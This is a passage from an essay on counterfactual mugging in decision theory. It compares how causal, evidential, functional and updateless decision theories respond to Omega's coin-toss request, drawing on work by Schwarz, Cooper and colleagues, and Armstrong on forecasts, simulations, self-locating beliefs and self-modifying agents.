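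Leong replied that the agent in Nesov's problem never made a commitment, and asked why a commitment it only would have made should matter. In Newcomb's problem, if you act as though you had committed to taking one box, you find that you were in effect committed all along, and you have the million. In the mugging, once you know the coin landed tails, you would rather find that you weren't committed, and you can make that true by refusing. Leong agreed that inconsistency counts against a way of deciding. He thought this might persuade someone to pay $100, but perhaps not to accept torture.

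Leong also in effect accused Demski of arguing in a circle. Demski had said that the notion of winning that matters is the one we hold while comparing ways of deciding. Leong asked why a defender of CDT couldn't say the same about Newcomb's problem, and Demski answered that from his present perspective CDT does worse there. But that perspective is what is in dispute. If you judge ways of deciding by their value before the toss, updateless choice is bound to win. Demski had noticed the same circularity on the other side, because an EDT agent that asks how best to act given what it will know in each situation arrives back at EDT. Neither test is neutral, so Demski's argument will mostly convince people who already think a plan that is good in advance should still be good when it is time to carry it out.

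Demski added that every agent was either built or evolved, and that a capable agent would modify itself to behave as it would have committed to behave. Leong accepted this for future muggings. The argument is less convincing when Omega has already read the agent's design, because a CDT agent sees no reason to commit itself after that point.

Demski conceded that an agent might reasonably refuse a few muggings before learning not to, and insisted only that it shouldn't refuse forever. Leong, who was asking about an agent that meets Omega once, said this concession sounded a lot like permission to refuse.

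### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT can recommend refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to attract blackmailers. Schwarz finds this insane. The blackmail has already happened, so avoiding it "isn't on the table", and he thinks that how you came to be in a situation is generally irrelevant to what you should do in it. He doesn't discuss the mugging, but the same reasoning applies, since the agent can choose whether to lose $100 but not how the coin landed.

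Supporters of FDT reply that agents who follow it end up richer. Schwarz says this depends on how you measure success. If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each meet a reliable Omega, the payers gain about $4.95 million in total and the refusers gain nothing. But among only the people Omega asks for money, about 500 payers have lost $100 each and about 500 refusers have lost nothing. Schwarz prefers to compare agents that face the same decision, however they came to face it, though he admits he can't prove that his test is better. In a separate post, he describes a plan that maximises expected utility but that you shouldn't follow, even if you are sure you will.

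He also has a technical objection. FDT requires the agent to consider what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not give. Mathematicians make impossible assumptions, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do so to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If FDT's output is "pay", assuming that it is "refuse" could let the agent conclude that Omega predicts refusal, that Omega predicts payment, or that Omega is a round square.

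Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead assume "I am the kind of agent who refuses", an ordinary claim that could be true. That assumption would be enough in the mugging, because Omega's forecast still varies with the kind of agent it is studying, and paying is still worth $4,950. The objection therefore affects how Yudkowsky and Soares state their theory more than the case for paying. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* similarly grants that FDT may be badly defined but argues that better-defined variants can do what FDT was meant to do.

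Schwarz's change would also avoid one of FDT's strangest results. Suppose you know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If not having children were the right choice under FDT, you might never have existed, so under FDT you should have them. One reader objected that your father can't have faced the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on his decision as yours did. Schwarz replied that he had assumed only that you have reason to believe your father did. Either way, a forecast of your own conduct is connected to your choice much more closely than the decision of a parent who follows the same theory.

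To build a successful agent, Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. A CDT agent with enough pride will refuse a blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate. Ordinary kindness wouldn't be enough in the mugging, since nobody in the tails world gets the $10,000. The agent would need to care more about being someone who pays Omega than about keeping the $100. A designer who expected Omega to visit could give the agent that preference, and CDT would then recommend paying.

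### Omega asks whichever way the coin lands

Leong still wanted a better argument for paying, and he and another LessWrong user independently came up with the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. In it, Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. Omega then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

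| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 however the coin lands, and one that never pays ends up with $0. Here, the agent that never pays can't dismiss its loss as something that happened only in another possible world. Leong took this as a counterexample to the principle that you should consider only possibilities that fit what you know. He concluded that we should evaluate whole policies instead of single acts.

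Another participant replied that you can pay in this game without giving up that principle. If the coin landed tails, Omega's prediction of what you would have done on heads is a fact about the actual world that you don't yet know. Since the side of the coin gives you no reason to decide differently, paying now is strong evidence that you would also have paid on heads. An EDT agent can therefore accept that the coin landed tails, expect $9,900 if it pays and $0 if it refuses, and pay. The same agent refuses in the ordinary mugging, where Omega's prediction can't affect the money once the coin has landed tails. A CDT agent refuses in both games. The symmetric version therefore separates EDT from CDT, as Newcomb's problem does.

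Leong agreed that paying in the symmetric version doesn't commit anyone to paying in the ordinary one. He suggested having Omega ask for $100 on one side and $200 on the other, so that an agent couldn't simply assume it would act the same way on both. But willingness to pay $100 is good evidence of willingness to pay $200 at these stakes, and an EDT agent will pay $100 if doing so raises its probability of having won the $10,000 by more than one percentage point. The two requests would have to differ so much that one decision revealed almost nothing about the other. An agent that chooses a policy could then still win on both sides, while an EDT agent might not.

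That would be a good reason to choose policies when the agent itself collects the reward, but in the ordinary mugging the agent doesn't collect it. LessWrong's current entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, calls the ordinary mugging a "mixed-upside" case. Someone who cares only about outcomes in the actual world can pay in every symmetric game and still refuse Omega when it asks only on tails.

### How accurate does the forecast have to be?

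An Omega that works from a design or a record will sometimes be wrong. Let p be the probability that it forecasts payment when the agent's policy is to pay, and q the probability that it forecasts payment when the policy is to refuse. The ex ante values are:

- Paying: 0.5 × $10,000 × p − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000p − $50
- Refusing: 0.5 × $10,000 × q = $5,000q

Let d = p − q. Paying is better when 5,000d is greater than 50, so d must be greater than 0.01, the same one-percentage-point margin that updateless choice required.

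If Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying has the higher expected value as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who know an artificial agent's inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If Omega were that accurate, paying would be worth $4,450 on average. Refusing would be worth $500, because Omega would mistake one refuser in ten for a payer.

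Overall accuracy can be misleading, though. If 95% of people would pay and Omega forecasts payment for everyone, it is right 95% of the time, but d is zero and paying is worth $50 less on average than refusing. If Omega instead forecasts payment for 30% of payers and 25% of refusers, it is wrong about most payers, but paying is worth $200 more on average than refusing.

The value of d also depends on which part of the agent Omega can detect. In a discussion of Newcomb's problem, a LessWrong reader imagined a predictor that could detect someone's unconscious dispositions but not their conscious deliberation. Such an Omega might forecast payment more often for payers than for refusers, because dispositions influence choices. But if you already know your own dispositions, you learn nothing more about the forecast by deciding to pay, so d is zero for you. If Omega can also detect a little of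 your deliberation, d may well exceed one percentage point.

All of these figures give heads a probability of 1/2. If the agent's probability for heads is h, paying is worthwhile when

$10,000 × h × d > $100 × (1 − h).

The required d is 1% at h = 1/2 and 49% at h = 2%. Once h falls below about 1%, even a perfect forecast isn't enough, so an agent that has ruled out heads won't pay however good the forecaster is. An EDT agent pays in Bill's simulation case because the simulation raises h back to 1/2. A sufficiently detailed forecast might do the same, depending on what Omega computes to make it.

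## Which predictions can be treated as simulations

Cooper and colleagues suggest that even when a predictor (their "Demon") runs no copy of the agent, the agent should perhaps believe that it might be "an entity in Newcomb's Demon's mind". A CDT agent that believed this about Omega could no longer rule out heads, so it could pay a forecaster for the same reason it pays a simulator.

Their motive is the view that something counts as a copy of you, and so as something you might be, because of how it behaves or functions. An exact simulation qualifies because it does whatever you do. If Omega's forecast also matches whatever you do, perhaps you should treat the forecast as an exact copy too, however Omega makes it.

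This is hard to accept in the mugging. When the coin lands heads, an Omega that only forecasts doesn't ask anyone for money or tell anyone how the coin fell. You have just heard an honest Omega say "tails", yet you would have to believe that you may be a calculation that has heard nothing. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave such differences out of their model, because accounting for them can prevent CDT from reaching the best policy. For example, suppose identical twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours. Each can tell from her shoes which twin she is, so she can't think that she might be the other one, even though the other still reasons exactly as she does.

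### The dependence function

The model describes the link between the agent and the prediction with a dependence function, F. From here on, p is the probability that the agent pays on tails, and F(p) is the probability that it is predicted to pay. The ex ante value of a policy is then

0.5 × $10,000 × F(p) − 0.5 × $100 × p = 5,000F(p) − 50p.

F represents what the agent believes about this link and doesn't specify how Omega makes its prediction. The agent's choice must also still be evidence about the prediction after the agent has taken into account everything else it knows. Neal makes this a condition of a genuine Newcomb's problem, and counts even private facts as part of what the agent knows, such as having hated a course on decision theory.

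If Omega runs one copy on heads, F(p) = p and the policy is worth 4,950p. If Omega makes forecasts that are 90% accurate for payers and refusers alike, F(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p and the policy is worth 500 + 3,950p. Both values rise with p, so the agent should always pay in either case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the same formula for a predictor in Newcomb's problem that reads the agent's policy without running the agent. The paper's learning agent consistently chose the best policy, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below.

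An Omega that runs copies could produce the same function as the 90% accurate forecaster. For example, on heads it could run a copy 80% of the time and follow the copy's answer, and toss another coin the rest of the time. There is then an average of 0.4 copies and 0.5 real agents facing the request, so thirding gives the agent a credence of 4/9 that it is a copy. Paying is worth

4/9 × $10,000 − 5/9 × $100 ≈ $4,389.

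Alternatively, Omega could always run a copy on heads and reverse its answer 10% of the time. The agent then has credence 1/2 that it is a copy. A copy that pays raises the chance of the reward by 80 percentage points, so paying is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $3,950. A CDT agent would pay if it imagined its forecaster working in either of these ways.

Now suppose that Omega runs three copies on heads and gives the reward only if all three pay. Then F(p) = p³, and the ex ante value is 5,000p³ − 50p, which is still $4,950 for an agent that always pays. Thirding gives a credence of 3/4 to being a copy and 1/4 to being the real agent. A copy's payment makes a difference only if the other two copies also pay, which has a probability of p². A CDT agent therefore values paying at

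3/4 × $10,000 × p² − 1/4 × $100 = 7,500p² − 25.

If it expects always to pay, this comes to +$7,475. If it expects to refuse, it comes to −$25, so refusing is ratifiable even though it gives up $4,950. The same thing happened when Omega ran two copies, and the formula shows why. The ex ante value changes with p at a rate of 15,000p² − 50, which is twice the CDT agent's figure, so the agent in effect judges paying by the slope of the ex ante curve at its present policy. That slope is negative at p = 0, even though the curve reaches $4,950 at p = 1.

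This holds for every problem that has an exact simulation model. Cooper and colleagues prove that a policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent with thirding exactly when no small shift of probability towards any act would raise the ex ante value. The agent can use any simulation model that reproduces F. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls such policies first-order optima because the condition tests only the slope of the ex ante value.

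### Which functions have an exact simulation model?

Suppose Omega runs N copies that randomise independently, then predicts payment with a probability that depends on their answers. The probability of a given sequence of answers is the product of a p for each payment and a (1 − p) for each refusal. F(p) is the sum of these products over all possible sequences, each multiplied by the probability that Omega predicts payment after seeing that sequence.

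F must therefore be a polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients, and so must 1 − F, the probability that Omega predicts refusal. Cooper and colleagues prove the converse, that any function meeting this condition has an exact simulation model. A function may need rearranging to show that it qualifies. For example, 3p² − 2p³ has a negative coefficient, but it equals 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is the probability that at least two of three copies pay.

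An easier test applies when the agent has only two acts to choose from. A polynomial F has an exact simulation model if it is always 0, always 1, or strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p is. Cooper and colleagues give 4p(1 − p) as an example of a function that fails this test. In the mugging, it would describe an Omega that is certain to reward an agent that pays half the time, and certain not to reward one that always pays or always refuses. If the agent always refuses, all its copies refuse, so Omega must predict refusal whenever it sees N refusals. But if the agent pays half the time, all its copies still refuse with probability (1/2)ᴺ. Omega would then predict refusal, so it can't be certain to reward this agent, however many copies it runs.

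Things other than predictors can also depend on an agent's policy. In the paper's main example, police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank, and each must either cooperate with her sister or testify against her. Theodora takes a drug that prevents her from forming new memories, and she chooses on two separate awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 2 if neither does.

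Dorothea thinks that her sister reasons much as she does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, each time she woke, she simulated Dorothea three times, then followed the majority of the simulations with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Two awakenings would mean six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Thirding therefore gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation in her sister's mind, although nobody in the story simulates anyone.

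With this belief, a CDT agent in Dorothea's place has three ratifiable policies. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is the best policy, worth about 2.19. Never cooperating is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is worth about 1.68 and is the worst of all possible policies.

### Approximate simulations

In another version of the twins' story, F contains a square root. No finite number of simulations can reproduce this function exactly, because it isn't a polynomial. But Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. Omega runs many copies, calculates the proportion that pay, and applies F to that proportion. If three out of four copies pay, it predicts payment with probability F(0.75). As the number of copies grows, the best policies of these approximate problems approach the best policies of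 the original.

However, approximation alone is a weak test of a policy. An oddly chosen series of approximations can make many poor policies look ratifiable by adding tiny ripples to the curve, because the slope is zero at the top and bottom of each ripple. The best policy has an advantage because ratifiable policies approach it in every series of approximations.

Cooper and colleagues then drop the simulations. Their rule, Generalised Generalised Thirding, works for every differentiable F, meaning one whose graph has a definite slope at every point. When the agent shifts its policy a little towards some act, the probability of each prediction shifts too. The rule treats the predictions' shift as a move towards a target at ρ times the speed of the agent's own shift, and multiplies the agent's credence that it is the prediction by ρ. If an exact simulation model with N copies exists, setting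 ρ = N gives the same beliefs as that model.

In the mugging, the forecast exists on heads and the real agent on tails. If the real agent has a weight of 1, the agent's credence that it is the forecast is ρ/(1 + ρ). As the forecast, it would raise the chance of the reward by F′(p)/ρ if it paid, where F′(p) is the slope of F at the agent's present policy. Paying is therefore worth

[ρ/(1 + ρ)] × [F′(p)/ρ] × $10,000 − [1/(1 + ρ)] × $100 = ($10,000F′(p) − $100)/(1 + ρ).

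The agent prefers to pay whenever the slope is greater than 0.01, the familiar margin of one percentage point. The weight affects the size of the result but never its sign.

This rule can require extreme beliefs. When F(p) = 4p(1 − p), the best policy is to pay 49.875% of the time, because the slope of F is 0.01 there. The conditions on the weights then require ρ to be at least 802, so the agent must be more than 99.8% confident that it is Omega's forecast, even though it knows that Omega is not running a copy of it.

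### A predictor with a threshold

The approach can fail when F is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some discontinuous functions, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy ratifiable for a CDT agent. Reasonable beliefs, as they define them, must meet two conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, including the real agent, and must think that its choice makes that copy more likely to choose the same way. Second, it must give no credence to being in a situation that never arises under its policy.

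In their proof, the Demon poisoned a bottle of wine yesterday if it predicted any chance that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy reasons that if it is real, the wine is safe and it would gain by drinking. If it is the Demon's prediction, its choice doesn't matter, because the real agent won't drink anyway. So it wants to drink, and the best policy isn't ratifiable.

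A different example, which is not part of the paper's proof, shows the problem in the mugging. Suppose Omega gives the reward exactly when the agent's probability of paying is at least 90%, so F(p) is 1 for p ≥ 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to pay exactly 90% of the time, which is worth $5,000 − $45 = $4,955, or $5 more than always paying. If Omega asks for $200 instead of $100, the best policy is the same and is worth $4,910.

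A CDT agent can keep to this policy only if it is indifferent between paying and refusing, since otherwise it would always choose the option it preferred. Suppose it has a credence of 1/2 that it is the forecast, and believes that the forecast's decision to pay would raise the chance of the reward by one percentage point. When Omega asks for $100, paying is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $0, so the agent is indifferent. When Omega asks for $200, paying is worth −$50 under the same beliefs, so the agent prefers to refuse. If the assumed effect is raised to two percentage points, the agent is indifferent when asked for $200 but prefers to pay when asked for $100.

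| Assumed effect of the forecast's choice | Value of paying when Omega asks for $100 | Value of paying when Omega asks for $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $0 | −$50 |
| 2 percentage points | +$50 | $0 |

Changing the credence of 1/2 doesn't help, because the agent would have to be certain that it isn't real to be indifferent at both prices. It also can't adjust its beliefs to suit the price, because Cooper and colleagues don't allow self-locating beliefs to depend on the payoffs. They do allow beliefs to depend on the agent's policy, which is why smooth functions don't create the same problem. Suppose that instead of jumping at p = 0.9, F climbs steeply from 10% to 90% as p goes from about 0.89 to 0.91. The best policy is then to pay about 95.0% of the time at $100 and about 94.6% at $200. Because these policies differ, the beliefs can differ too. With a sharp threshold, the best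 policy is the same at both prices, so the beliefs must also be the same.

Dropping the requirements for reasonable beliefs doesn't help either. Another of the paper's proofs varies the payoffs in a similar way, using functions that climb in tiny steps and can be arbitrarily close to F(p) = p. For the best policy to be ratifiable whatever the payoffs, the agent must believe that its choice makes no difference. But every policy that involves any randomising is then ratifiable, so the beliefs don't help the agent choose between them.

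Cooper and colleagues also need to assume that the agent and its simulation randomise independently. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor has run a simulation of you and put $3 in the box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If you and the simulation randomise independently, picking a box at random gains you 50 cents on average. If your random choices always match the simulation's, you always pick the empty box, so the best policy is to take neither. But if you expect to take neither, each box has an even chance of holding the $3, so you want to take one. A computer program's random choices could easily match its simulation's if the predictor copied its random number generator too.

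### Are these beliefs more than bookkeeping?

Cooper and colleagues say they want beliefs that justify good policies, not just the policies themselves. Their ban on beliefs that depend on the payoffs rules out the crudest wishful thinking, since an agent can't decide that it is probably a copy just because copies would profit by paying. But too many beliefs still work equally well. An agent facing the 90% accurate forecaster would pay whether its credence that it is a copy was 4/9, 1/2, or as close to certainty as it liked, which it could reach by imagining extra copies whose answers Omega ignores. If Omega really ran copies, the agent could learn how many there were and adjust its credence to match, but it can't do this if Omega only makes a forecast, because there are no copies to count.

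The beliefs also don't behave like ordinary beliefs about the coin. Suppose the agent has a credence of 1/2 that it is a forecast made on heads, and a bystander offers it a bet on heads at generous odds. The agent should decline, because the forecast can't place a bet, and Omega asks the real agent to pay only on tails, when the bet would lose. This credence thus gives the agent a reason to pay Omega but no reason to bet on heads with anyone else. It seems to measure how much weight the agent gives to the forecast's effects rather than how likely it thinks heads is.

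The original motive doesn't extend as far as the mathematics either. It applied to things that act exactly as the agent does, whereas Generalised Generalised Thirding applies to anything whose behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's. For example, an Omega that rewards only agents it expects to refuse has F(p) = 1 − p, and one can model this exactly as a copy whose answer Omega reverses. The agent would then identify with something that always does the opposite of what the agent does. An Omega that works from statistics is a harder case, because its forecasts can have the same F as an imperfect simulation. But Neal's functionalist reason for thinking that you might be the simulation doesn't apply here, because a table of other people's choices has no experiences for you to confuse with your own.

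There is also a more general reason to doubt that beliefs should be chosen for the decisions they lead to. Shaw (2013), in *De se belief and rational choice*, argues that rational choices sometimes don't depend on credences of this kind, so we may not be able to work out the right credences from the right choices. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* resists similar reasoning in the opposite direction, defending the use of EDT with beliefs such as thirding's against the objection that bookmakers can exploit this combination. A bad choice may be the fault of the decision rule rather than the belief, and even a good choice may not show which belief was right. For instance, Tewolde and colleagues prove that if an agent never faces the same choice twice in one run of events, CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing accept the same policies. The mugging with a single copy on heads is such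 a case, so paying there can't count in favour of either combination.

The proposal is therefore most useful to someone who already accepts its view of identity. If you are a causal decision theorist and sincerely think that you might be anything that functions as you do, you have a reason to pay a forecaster without adopting updateless choice or functional decision theory. The theorems give no reason to adopt that view of identity. An agent also needs to know F before it can form these beliefs, and once it knows F, it can directly find the p that maximises 5,000F(p) − 50p.

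## An agent deciding whether to defer to its past self

An agent that has heard "tails", and doesn't believe it could itself be Omega's forecast, might still pay out of deference to its predecessor, an earlier version of itself that knew less. Before the toss, the predecessor would have valued the policy of paying at $4,950. Armstrong (2017) argues in *Acausal trade* that the predecessor's preference isn't always a reason to pay. The post is part of an Alignment Forum series about trade between agents that can't affect or communicate with each other.

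Armstrong once criticised CDT on the grounds that it shouldn't matter whether a predictor simulates an agent or predicts its choice in some other way. In the post, he says he now thinks that argument is wrong. He doesn't explain why, but his discussion of past selves suggests a reason.

### A mugging that comes as a surprise

Armstrong imagines an agent that combines parts of two decision theories. Like an FDT agent, it recognises that its choice is correlated with an accurate forecast of that choice, even if neither causes the other. But it still has the decision-making module of a CDT agent, which it can replace if it sees a reason to. Omega then appears without warning and tells it that the coin landed tails. Armstrong's argument for refusing has four steps:

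1. An agent should change the way it makes decisions when it expects to profit from the change.
2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent expects to profit. It hasn't seen inside the opaque box, and if it becomes an agent that takes one box, the predictor has probably filled that box.
3. In the mugging, it would also have expected to profit if it had thought about the problem before hearing how the coin fell. Becoming an agent that pays would have been worth $4,950.
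4. Once it knows that the coin landed tails, becoming an agent that pays would only cost it $100. It should therefore stay as it is and refuse.

Armstrong says the agent "lucked out" by hearing the result before it had thought about the problem, and he sees no reason for it to undo its luck.

The fourth step depends on the agent ruling out heads. Armstrong's agent agrees with an FDT agent that refusing goes together with an unfavourable forecast, but it gives no weight to the heads case, where that forecast would have cost it $10,000. It therefore makes the same choices as an EDT agent in both problems. A full FDT agent would pay, and Armstrong doesn't deny this. He argues only that an agent of a different kind has no incentive to become one at that moment.

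If Armstrong is right, two agents with the same desires and the same evidence about the coin should act differently because one of them thought about counterfactual mugging last week. He accepts this. He thinks an agent should generally change into one that pays, and that any reasonable agent will do so early. This is easy enough to accept when the agent changed a week before the request, since it now follows a different rule.

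This is harder to accept when the gap is a few seconds. Suppose Omega explains the whole arrangement, pauses, and then reveals how the coin landed. During the pause the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2, so it should immediately change itself to pay on tails. If Omega instead begins with "the coin landed tails" and then explains the rest, the agent should refuse. An agent that meets the first Omega gains $4,950 on average, and one that meets the second gains nothing, although both Omegas make the same offer.

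Armstrong discusses a similar gap. He replaces the coin with something the agent can quickly check, such as a multiplication or a detail from a favourite book. Although the agent may be briefly unsure of the answer, Armstrong thinks it should clearly check before deciding whether to commit. By his own standard of profit, however, committing to pay is worthwhile once the agent's credence in the favourable answer is above about 1%, so his advice is right only if the agent is almost certain that the answer is unfavourable. An agent that would check first and refuse to pay on an unfavourable answer earns nothing, because Omega foresees the refusal and withholds the reward if the answer is favourable. In Armstrong's example, committing is no longer profitable because an honest Omega has already told the agent the answer, not because the answer is easy to check.

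### Why a CDT agent can't fix everything by rewriting itself

How early an agent must change its decision procedure depends on which correlations it recognises. Suppose Omega examines an agent on Monday and makes its forecast. On Tuesday the agent can rewrite its decision procedure. On Wednesday Omega tosses the coin and, if it lands tails, asks for $100. The table shows how much each kind of agent expects to gain by installing a rule to pay on tails, assuming Omega's forecasts are accurate.

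| When the agent could install the rule | Gain expected by a CDT agent | Gain expected by Armstrong's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before the examination | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| Tuesday, after the examination | −$50 | +$4,950 |
| Wednesday, after hearing "tails" | −$100 | −$100 |

On Tuesday, the CDT agent declines to commit itself to paying, as it does after any scan, because the commitment can't change Monday's forecast and adds a 50% chance of losing $100. It would pay up to $50 to stop a programmer from committing it to pay. Omega can work this out on Monday, so it forecasts that the agent will leave itself unchanged and refuse to pay.

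Soares and Fallenstein describe the same failure in an agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change. If it misses that chance, neither the agent nor its copy will rewrite itself when given another chance after the copying. Each assumes that the other's decision is independent of its own, although the two are certain to decide alike. The agent wants the same things before and after the copying, but it no longer believes that its choice can affect what the copy does.

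For this reason, Soares and Fallenstein reject the suggestion that designers could leave an intelligent system to improve its own decision theory. A CDT agent would rewrite itself to do well in problems that begin after the rewrite, but it would still do badly in those that had already begun. Anyone with a copy of its original source code could put it into such a problem. In one example, a blackmailer with the old code demands $100 million, and the agent might pay $49 million to avoid a modification that would have deterred him.

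Yudkowsky and Soares give CDT some credit because its flaws can be identified by its own standards, but they conclude that a theory on which agents should abandon it as soon as possible isn't a strong candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. Causal decision theorists traditionally answer that refusing is dominant, because it leaves the agent $100 richer on tails whatever Omega forecast. This is true, but an agent that refuses for this reason can't earn the $10,000.

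*Son of CDT*, an article on the website Arbital, describes the successor that a CDT agent would write for itself. In Newcomb's problem, the successor takes one box if Omega examined the successor, but both boxes if Omega examined the original agent and worked out what successor that agent would write. The successor treats the moment of rewriting as having "magical significance", and so will any further agents it creates.

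In the mugging, this successor could meet two Omegas that make the same offer and predict equally well. It would pay the one that examined it after the rewriting and refuse the one that examined it a day earlier, before the rewriting. The CDT agent has a reason to make this distinction, since paying an Omega that has already finished its examination appears to cost $50 on average and bring no benefit.

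But the successor can follow such a rule only if it knows when Omega examined it. Suppose it will never find out, and let e be the probability, at the time of rewriting, that the examination is still to come. The CDT agent then calculates that a rule to pay every Omega is worth $5,000e − $50, so it installs the rule if e is above 1%. If the examination had already taken place, an accurate Omega would have foreseen the new rule and predicted that the successor would pay. The agent would then gain $4,950 on average because it didn't know the date.

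### When the predecessor ran a simulation

A CDT agent that missed its chance to rewrite itself can still have a reason to pay if its predecessor planned by simulation. Suppose that, to decide how to act if Omega asks for money, the predecessor simulates itself hearing "tails" and the request. It sends the simulation's answer to Omega, which uses it as its forecast. The agent now hearing the request may be that simulation.

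Let c be the cost of paying if the agent is real, and b the gain that paying brings about if it is the simulation. If its credence in being the simulation is x, it should pay when

x × b > (1 − x) × c, that is, when x > c/(b + c).

For a cost of $100 and a gain of $10,000, the threshold is 100/10,100, or about 0.99%. This assumes that the predecessor runs the simulation only after the coin lands heads. If it runs the simulation before the toss, paying wins only an even chance of the $10,000, so the expected gain b is $5,000 and the threshold rises to about 1.96%.

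An agent that uses thirding reaches the threshold easily. If its predecessor was certain to run one simulation before the toss, there is on average one simulated request and half a real one, so the agent's credence in being the simulation is 2/3. Even if the predecessor only sometimes plans a simulation, the agent should pay as long as the chance that it did so is above 1%. The 1% figure is the same whether the simulation runs before the toss or only after heads.

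The agent pays because it may itself be at the earlier stage, with the $10,000 still to win. This is hardly deference, since the agent isn't setting aside what it knows in favour of what an earlier self wanted. Armstrong makes a similar point about a different deal. He says that agreeing is profitable for an agent's simulation but never for the real agent, and that it may be profitable for an agent that doesn't know which it is. This is a good reason to give up his old argument that simulation and prediction should be equivalent, because someone in the agent's apparent position could gain by paying only if the predecessor used a simulation rather than just making a forecast.

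The agent may also remember its predecessor's methods, which gives it evidence it would never have about Omega's. Suppose it remembers running the simulation yesterday and reading the result. A faithful simulation that began before that point wouldn't contain a memory of how the simulation ended, so the agent can conclude that it is real and refuse to pay. An instance without the memory can conclude that it is the simulation and pay. The simulation would then be a poor predictor of what the real agent does, and a reliable Omega wouldn't use it. To keep the two alike, the predecessor would have to erase its own memory of the simulation or give the simulated agent a false one. An agent that is open with its later selves about how it plans therefore can't give them a reason to pay by leaving them unsure whether they are simulated.

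The predecessor does have one advantage over Omega, which is that it may be able to design its simulations to work for the benefit of the real agent. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that uses the chance of being a simulation to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, has to assume that a simulated agent would do this. The post's author isn't sure the assumption is reasonable, but thinks anyone designing such an agent would want to build this in. An artificial agent that writes its own simulations can do so, unlike a person who merely imagines tomorrow's conversation with Omega.

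### When the predecessor only made a forecast

Suppose the predecessor studied its own record, forecast that it would pay, and sent that forecast to Omega. If the coin lands heads, the agent receives $10,000. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100, though nobody in its world has benefited from the forecast. CDT and EDT agents refuse, while FDT and updateless agents pay because they still count the $10,000 they would have received on heads.

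Suppose instead that Omega gives nothing on heads, but gives the predecessor $5,000 before the toss if it forecasts that the agent will pay. The policy of paying still has an ex ante value of $5,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But the agent asked to pay on tails now has its predecessor's $5,000 if the forecast was favourable.

| When Omega pays for a favourable forecast | CDT | EDT | FDT or updateless |
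|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 after heads | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| $5,000 before the toss, and the agent hasn't checked its account | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| $5,000 before the toss, and the agent has seen the money | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The CDT agent refuses because paying now can't cause a payment that Omega has already made or withheld. The EDT agent pays if it hasn't checked its account, because it expects to be $4,900 richer overall if it pays and no richer if it refuses. Once it has seen the money, its choice is no longer evidence about whether Omega paid, so it keeps the $100. Neither agent treats having received the benefit as a reason to pay.

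Having spent the $5,000 might make a difference to you. Many people would then feel that they owed Omega its $100, and a CDT agent that cared enough about repaying people would also pay. This feeling could justify deferring to a predecessor whose gains you have inherited. It is a much weaker reason to defer in the original mugging, where your predecessor's forecast has left you nothing to repay.

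Your own forecast of your choice may also be closer to a simulation than someone else's forecast of it. Cooper and colleagues mention that philosophers have discussed how predicting a person relates to simulating them, outside the debate about Newcomb's problem. To find out whether you would pay Omega, you might picture the scene and notice what you felt inclined to do, using much of the same reasoning you would later use to decide. But people who imagine hearing "tails" usually know they are imagining it. When you stand in front of Omega with the money in your hand, having once pictured the scene gives you little reason to think you are still picturing it.

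Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent that chooses whole policies acts, in a sense, as if it couldn't tell whether it is really making an observation or is only part of someone's prediction. The agent can know that it is real and still choose the same policy.

### When the predecessor never considered the case

In the surprise mugging, the agent's past self had never thought about Omega, so it had neither simulated the agent nor made a forecast. The agent can defer only to what its past self would have wanted if it had considered Omega's offer, and that depends on what we assume the past self knew.

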